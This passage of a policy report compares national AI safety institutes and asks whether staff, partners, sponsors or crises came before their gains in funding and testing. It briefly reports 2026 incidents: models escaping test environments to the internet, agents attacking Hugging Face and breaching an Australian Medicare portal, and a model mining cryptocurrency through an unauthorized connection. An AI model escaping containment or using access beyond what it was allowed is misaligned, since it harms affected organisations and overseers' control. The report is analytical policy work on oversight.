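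An African Union institute risks turning out like the bodies it was meant to improve on. Members could approve it and promise to lend it staff, but give it no budget. The annual forum would be the easiest of the five proposals to carry out and the least useful for testing, so several years of forums without benchmarks would be a bad sign. A first project, such as testing the most popular chatbots in Swahili, Hausa and Amharic before an election, would need only public access and a small team. It would also show whether governments were prepared to pay for more.

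### False assurance

The main objection to an institute with little technical capacity is that people may think somebody is checking the models when nobody is. A hospital manager who read in March 2026 that India's institute was building safety and trust could reasonably have assumed that its staff examined AI systems. A legislator might see less need for a new regulator, and a minister asked about a dangerous model could point to the institute. There is no documented case of anyone being harmed by relying on India's institute in this way, so the objection rests on what people may infer from its name.

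Indian officials' statements weaken the argument that India faces different risks. When Shrivastava called for regulation and guardrails in October, he cited Anthropic's Mythos and the attacks by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Those dangers come from the most advanced models, and a focus on applications would not have prepared India to assess them.

Relying on other countries' tests has become riskier too. In 2026 the US center stopped publishing its reports, and the British institute lost early access to American models for more than two weeks. A government with no evaluators cannot fill such a gap or judge whether a foreign result applies to its own languages and systems. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world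 and India will inherit their answers.

Of the four, the objection is weakest against France, which said at the start that it was coordinating existing bodies and has laboratories that can run tests. It is strongest against India, where official descriptions claimed much more than had been done. Kenya has claimed less, though the network's description of its members as "technical organisations" makes it sound more capable than it is. CnAISDA is harder to judge, because a Chinese official who needed a test might go directly to one of the research bodies.

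A country can therefore choose a small or scattered institute for good reasons, provided that it is honest about what the institute cannot do and somebody can test a model when it matters. Employing two or three evaluators who can read a British report critically and run a test in the national languages would cost very little compared with the British budget. India has universities and thousands of processors, so poverty seems an unlikely reason for it to have less than that.

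## Did pressure from staff, partners or crises come before the gains?

A pressure can explain an institute's gain only if it came first. Officials or budget papers should also connect the two, and similar institutes without that pressure should have gained less. Only a few gains have dates clear enough to test this way: Britain's money and first evaluators in 2023, Australia's plan for a testing team in November 2025, Japan's ¥8.8 billion and hiring targets in December 2025, the American center's agreements with three more developers in May 2026, and Canada's promise of a second C$50 million in June 2026.

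Most of these were decisions to pay for technical work, so it is easier to compare why governments funded their institutes than why staff began testing models.

### Evaluators mostly arrived after the money

AI safety institutes have usually received money before they recruited staff, whereas at the agency Tilcsik studied, the believers arrived before the practice changed. The British government committed £100 million before its taskforce had a team. Australia had funded its institute by February 2026 and had experienced recruits by July. Japan had the money by December 2025 and began asking ministries for staff two months later. There is no known case of a few evaluators joining a largely symbolic institute and then persuading the finance ministry to pay for more.

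Staff did help the British institute grow later. The Civil Service Commission confirms that it piloted a new arrangement because the institute asked for quicker hiring. The comparison with Japan's institute, which still described recruitment and pay as obstacles in March 2026, also supports the idea that people who know the market for evaluators can make it easier to hire more of them. But the British institute was already testing models when it made the request, so its staff were expanding capacity it already had.

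The American center's history suggests that good staff do not bring in money by themselves. Its evaluators designed new tests and had a strong reputation in Washington, but Congress kept its funding at $10 million a year. The Japanese Cabinet Office put the American center's staff at about 30 in 2024, with a target of 80. Transformer's July 2026 comparison with Britain is too imprecise to show whether the center then doubled in size or hardly grew.

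Japan's institute is harder to interpret. It had about 30 people but produced mainly guides. That would count against the recruitment explanation if several of the staff were evaluators, but some had second jobs elsewhere, and it is unclear how many could have designed a test.

### Moves between institutes, companies and nonprofits

The best-documented staff moves are from companies into institutes. Several of the British institute's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the American center's head of AI safety once worked at OpenAI. Moves between institutes are newer. Australia hired people from the British institute as well as from Google DeepMind. Charlton, the Australian minister, also expected his institute to gain from the British institute's "hard-won experience" through the agreement the two countries signed in May 2026.

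An institute can gain skill quickly by hiring from another institute, but this doesn't increase the total number of evaluators. When an evaluator leaves the British institute for the Australian one, the British institute is weaker until it finds a replacement. Some of its staff are on 24-month terms and will have to look for work anyway, so a younger institute is a natural place for them to go.

Departures to companies are harder to trace. Geoffrey Irving had left the British institute by October 2026, and the Associated Press reported that staff had left the American center, without giving numbers. Ministers have good reason to announce a recruit from Google DeepMind but no reason to announce an evaluator's departure for a higher salary, so the public record probably makes the movement into government look more one-sided than it is.

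Nonprofits and specialist firms also compete for these people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of organizations that grew up around the British institute and the Bletchley summit, including the think tank Centre for the Governance of AI and the testing firm Apollo Research. Evaluators at many of these organizations use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which makes it easier for them to change employers. This helps an institute hire staff but also makes them easier to poach. There are no good figures for how many people have moved in either direction.

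A company background can also cost someone a government job, as Transformer's account of Collin Burns's four days at the American center suggests.

### What network membership changed

All ten members of the international network have belonged since November 2024, but their technical capacity differs greatly. Britain had a strong team before the network existed. Japan mostly wrote guides for another year, and Kenya has shown no sign of having a dedicated institute. Membership alone therefore can't explain why some gained capacity and others did not.

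Pressure to found an AI safety institute may matter to a government that can already afford one. Australia joined the international network of institutes without having its own, and critics at home pointed out that it had endorsed the idea without setting one up. A year later, officials cited Australia's international commitments when they justified founding an institute. Kenya faced the same expectations but did not found one, presumably because it had less money to spend.

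Australia's AI Safety Institute says working with the network helps the country stay "informed, credible and connected", which a country can be without employing any evaluators.

Joint tests put pressure on a country to find evaluators, since somebody has to run its share, but a university or a national laboratory can supply them instead of the country's safety institute. Australian researchers contributed to joint tests before their government had announced an institute. Japan's institute led the network's work on joint testing while, in the Cabinet Office's judgment, it could not evaluate models itself. It generally relied on researchers at its partner bodies.

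Members are also limited in what they can safely give each other. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed that the British and American institutes consider whether each kind of information could include developers' sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. Under this proposal, the two institutes should by default share standards, evaluation software and lessons about how to build an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods. They should not share access to unreleased models with the whole network, though they might share it with a trusted ally.

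If the leading institutes behave this way, an institute with little technical capacity will find it easiest to get material for writing guides. It can adopt a foreign standard without hiring anyone to apply it. Inspect, by contrast, needs someone to run it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. British help has therefore probably made a first test easier for those institutes, but that doesn't mean it led them to hire an evaluator.

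Thurnherr argues that sharing builds capacity because institutes can avoid duplicating each other's work. A finance ministry could use the same argument against hiring. Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture", in which every institute depends on the same methods and nobody checks them. An institute with little technical capacity has another reason to duplicate work, because repeating a British test on a released model is a good way to learn how to run one. Nobody appears to have measured whether membership leads governments to hire more or fewer evaluators.

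Agreements with developers fit the timing better in one case. Japan's institute signed its memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, before the prime minister's order and the hiring drive. The Cabinet Office later planned for the institute to test new products from companies with such memoranda, so the agreement created work for future evaluators. But officials justified the expansion mainly by comparison with Britain and the United States. The American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, and its regular budget did not grow afterwards.

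Partners can also do the work in an institute's place. Charlton described the Australian institute's study of interacting AI agents as a collaboration with the Gradient Institute. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the department commissioned the Gradient Institute to do the study and released it in August as the safety institute's first publication. This was a sensible use of outside expertise by a two-month-old office, but it is weaker evidence of the office's own skill than Charlton's description suggested. The testing tool that NEC and other contractors built for Japan is similarly weak evidence of in-house skill.

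### The incidents of 2026

Three incidents in 2026 gave governments on several continents a reason to strengthen their institutes at roughly the same time. The governments responded differently, and comparing their responses is the best available test of whether crises lead institutes to build technical capacity.

The alarm over Claude Mythos began in early April, when the model, during a test, emailed Sam Bowman, Anthropic's head of model safety, that it was on the internet. The test had started with the model cut off from the internet, according to Japan Today's *Has AI become too powerful to control?*. The British institute then found Mythos Preview much better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattacks.

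In June the Trump administration issued its order on early access and then its export controls on Mythos and Fable. Japan's government published a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan that highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks using AI. Japan Herald reported the draft on 21 June.

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model, and an unreleased successor in a closed environment. It had told the models to look for software vulnerabilities and removed their guardrails. The models escaped to the internet and attacked the code-sharing site Hugging Face. Japan Today reports that OpenAI's account suggests the company did not notice early enough to warn Hugging Face. Two members of Congress soon unveiled a bipartisan bill that would require makers of the most powerful models to include a way to shut them off.

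The British institute had its own accident during a cyber test that month. In August, *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute...* (Kahn, 2026) called for closer oversight of the institute. When an institute causes an incident, the crisis may lead to questions about its methods before it leads to any funding.

The Australian breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public two months after it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, OpenAI's researchers had been using the agent to study public spending on medicines (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the episode occurred during the company's internal training and evaluation,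 and refers to government websites in the plural.

OpenAI learned of the breach in August while reviewing what its models had done. On 10 September it emailed a general government mailbox, and the report reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days later. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Coker reports that investigators had by then found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

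Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to involve the federal police. Within a week, officials had told departments to check the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI apologized and promised money for cyber defenses and a local response task force.

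On 10 November Albanese announced plans for a regulator to enforce safety standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to keep models secure throughout development and notify the government quickly of incidents, or face financial penalties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) mentions no additional staff or money for the safety institute. The crisis was not the only cause of even the regulator, because Albanese was already talking about his government's AI standards legislation in September.

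The institute gained so little from the breach partly because of the kind of breach it was. The institute's staff had been at work for 16 days when the agent broke in, and the agent was part of OpenAI's internal work. A government tester who sees a model shortly before its release would probably have missed this, however skilled. A duty to report incidents deals with the problem more directly. Charlton had said in July, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach, that Australia was doing its safety work "while models are still in the lab".

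### One expansion came before the incidents

On 19 December 2025, almost four months before the Mythos alarm, Takaichi ordered Japan's institute to expand. The institute's budget increase, proportionally the largest at any institute that started with little capacity, therefore did not require any of the three incidents.

A scare did come before the order. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool to run most of a cyber-espionage campaign, with people doing only about 10–20% of the work. The ruling party mentioned AI-driven cyberattacks in its proposals, and Takaichi referred to growing anxiety about AI safety. But the party also told the government to make good use of the supplementary budget, so most of the decisions about money had probably been made before she spoke, leaving little time for Anthropic's report to influence them.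 In its April plan, the Cabinet Office put the comparison with British and American resources at the front and the espionage case in the reference material at the back.

The incidents did more to change what Japan wanted its institute to test than to increase the institute's size. The Basic Plan that followed the Mythos alarm added cyber evaluations but, unlike the first plan, set no staff target.

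A crisis may well help an institute gain access, because a worried president can press companies much faster than he can get money from Congress. Critics of the crisis explanation usually cite the United States, where the center's budget was still $10 million a year in November. That evidence is good but incomplete, since Congress sets budgets slowly and the administration had asked for $28 million for fiscal 2027. The center also gained agreements with three more developers in May, a month after the Mythos alarm, and Axios connected the expansion of testing to a White House turn toward safety.

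Even that benefit was limited. The June order gave the lead on cyber testing to other agencies, and officials worried about Mythos told the center to stop publishing. The fear of capable models that had made testing more valuable also led the British institute, the strongest of the institutes, to lose early access to new American models. The loss lasted until October, when Britain's AI minister announced that the institute would keep testing them, as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

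Canada's second C$50 million came two months after the Mythos alarm. But it was part of a national AI strategy, and such strategies usually take much longer than two months to prepare. Incidents were also so frequent by then that almost any decision would have come soon after one. In March, for example, developers affiliated with Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after it connected to an outside server without permission.

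### Sponsors, Britain and industry

Support from a powerful leader explains the British and Japanese funding better than any of the three pressures. Sunak backed his institute before it had staff, and Takaichi instructed two ministers to gather people from across government. Both leaders also wanted to host an AI summit. Sunak held his at Bletchley, and Takaichi ordered officials to bring one to Japan as soon as possible. The leaders may therefore have funded technical work partly for prestige.

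Explaining gains by a strong sponsor risks being circular if sponsors are judged strong by the money that follows. India's IT minister announced an institute in January 2025, and sixteen months later it was still advertising for a director. If he doesn't count as a strong sponsor because little happened, no case could count against the explanation. A fairer test would be to identify earlier signs of commitment, such as orders to named officials with deadlines, and then check whether money followed. Takaichi's order would count as commitment, but it probably came after the first large sum.

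The evidence of rivalry with Britain is unusually direct in Japan. The Cabinet Office compared the staff and budgets of the Japanese and British institutes, and listed Britain's as having more than 200 people, 90 of them specialists, and a target of 300. The ruling party named Britain as the benchmark, and Takaichi set a goal of 200 staff. But officials also wanted to combine the best features of British, European and other approaches, so they were not simply copying Britain.

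In Australia, by contrast, Senator David Pocock compared the institute's funding with Britain's only after the government had set it, and there is no sign that this led to more money. Every government could see Britain's example, and most did much less than Japan. Comparison with Britain probably has an effect only when a minister cares about the result.

Industrial policy better explains what the money bought. The Cabinet Office says Japan's institute is meant to help make the country the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Takaichi gave her order in a list that also included Japanese AI models for robots and more than ¥1 trillion of investment. The ¥8.8 billion for the institute is only about 2% of the more than ¥400 billion that she said her latest economic package provided for AI. Japan bought a lot of guides, certification and checking tools, which are reasonable purchases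 if the aim is to help companies sell AI that customers trust.

Other governments use similar arguments. Canada put its new money in an AI strategy that also promotes Canadian companies. Charlton said a lack of public trust was the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the organizations around Britain's institute and summit with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy. But industrial policy doesn't explain differences in testing well, because nearly every government wants a successful AI industry. India, for example, has a national AI program with thousands of processors, but its institute still has no known tests of its own.

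### When security agencies take the work

Governments can respond strongly to AI incidents while their institutes stay much the same, partly because they transfer work to security agencies. In the United States, the NSA's director now decides which models are capable enough for the government to ask to see them. This may improve the government's testing without adding any evaluators to the civilian center.

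Australia has moved in a similar direction on a smaller scale. On 10 August, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice using the episode to illustrate its existing guidance on AI agents (ASD, 2026). *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, from its cybersecurity arm (ASD's ACSC), also offers practical advice. The Directorate already had the staff and channels to respond to incidents, while the safety institute was only just releasing its first publication.

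Working with a security agency can still strengthen an institute. The British institute has had an interim director from GCHQ, and its own staff test for cyber and chemical dangers. Australia's signals agency is a technical partner of the Australian institute and could train its evaluators. The outcome depends on which organisation keeps the testing staff once the urgent work is over.

The table sets the main gains beside the pressures that came before them.

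| | Main gain | What came before it | Did officials connect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Money and evaluators in 2023 | A prime minister's backing, with a summit planned | Yes |
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion and a target of 60 staff | British example, Anthropic memorandum, espionage report | Yes for Britain, less clearly for the others |
| Australia | A funded testing team | Network membership and summit declarations | Yes |
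| United States | Agreements with three more developers | Mythos alarm | Only the timing and press reports suggest it |
| Canada | A second C$50 million, promised | Planning for a national strategy, Mythos alarm | Yes for the strategy |
| India and Kenya | No clear gain in testing | A ministerial launch in India, network membership in Kenya | No gain to connect |

### About a dozen cases

These comparisons can rule out simple claims, such as that network membership is enough to build a testing team, but they can't measure how much each cause contributed. There are only about a dozen institutes and seven possible causes: staff, partners, crises, sponsors, rivalry, industrial policy and security agencies. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations.

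The institutes also influence one another, so they are not independent cases. Japan used Britain as its benchmark, Australia hired British staff, and all the institutes learned of the same incidents. The richest governments are also the most likely to have strong universities, attract AI companies and receive visits from those companies' chief executives, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an agreement from the effect of money.

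Officials' explanations are useful but selective. A briefing that justifies an institute by citing international commitments may leave out that a minister wanted a good announcement. Japan's Cabinet Office was asking for a larger role when it wrote its account of the country's weakness. The *Terms of Reference* for Australia's review, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), concern the government's arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident. A review with that remit would naturally recommend ways to respond to incidents, whether or not the country also needed more evaluators.

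Uneven disclosure distorts the ranking of institutes. Britain publishes many of its tests, while the American center has stopped publishing its own. In July 2026 Weatherall called Charlton's speech the most detailed public account so far of what Australia's institute would do. Anyone judging from public information will mistake quiet testing for a failure to respond to a crisis, and a minister's frequent statements for a good response.

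A three-year record also leaves little time to judge the effect of incidents that happened in its third year. Many governments will not have a full chance to respond through a regular budget until 2027. If Congress approves the $28 million then, the American center will be a less clear example of an incident that brought no money.
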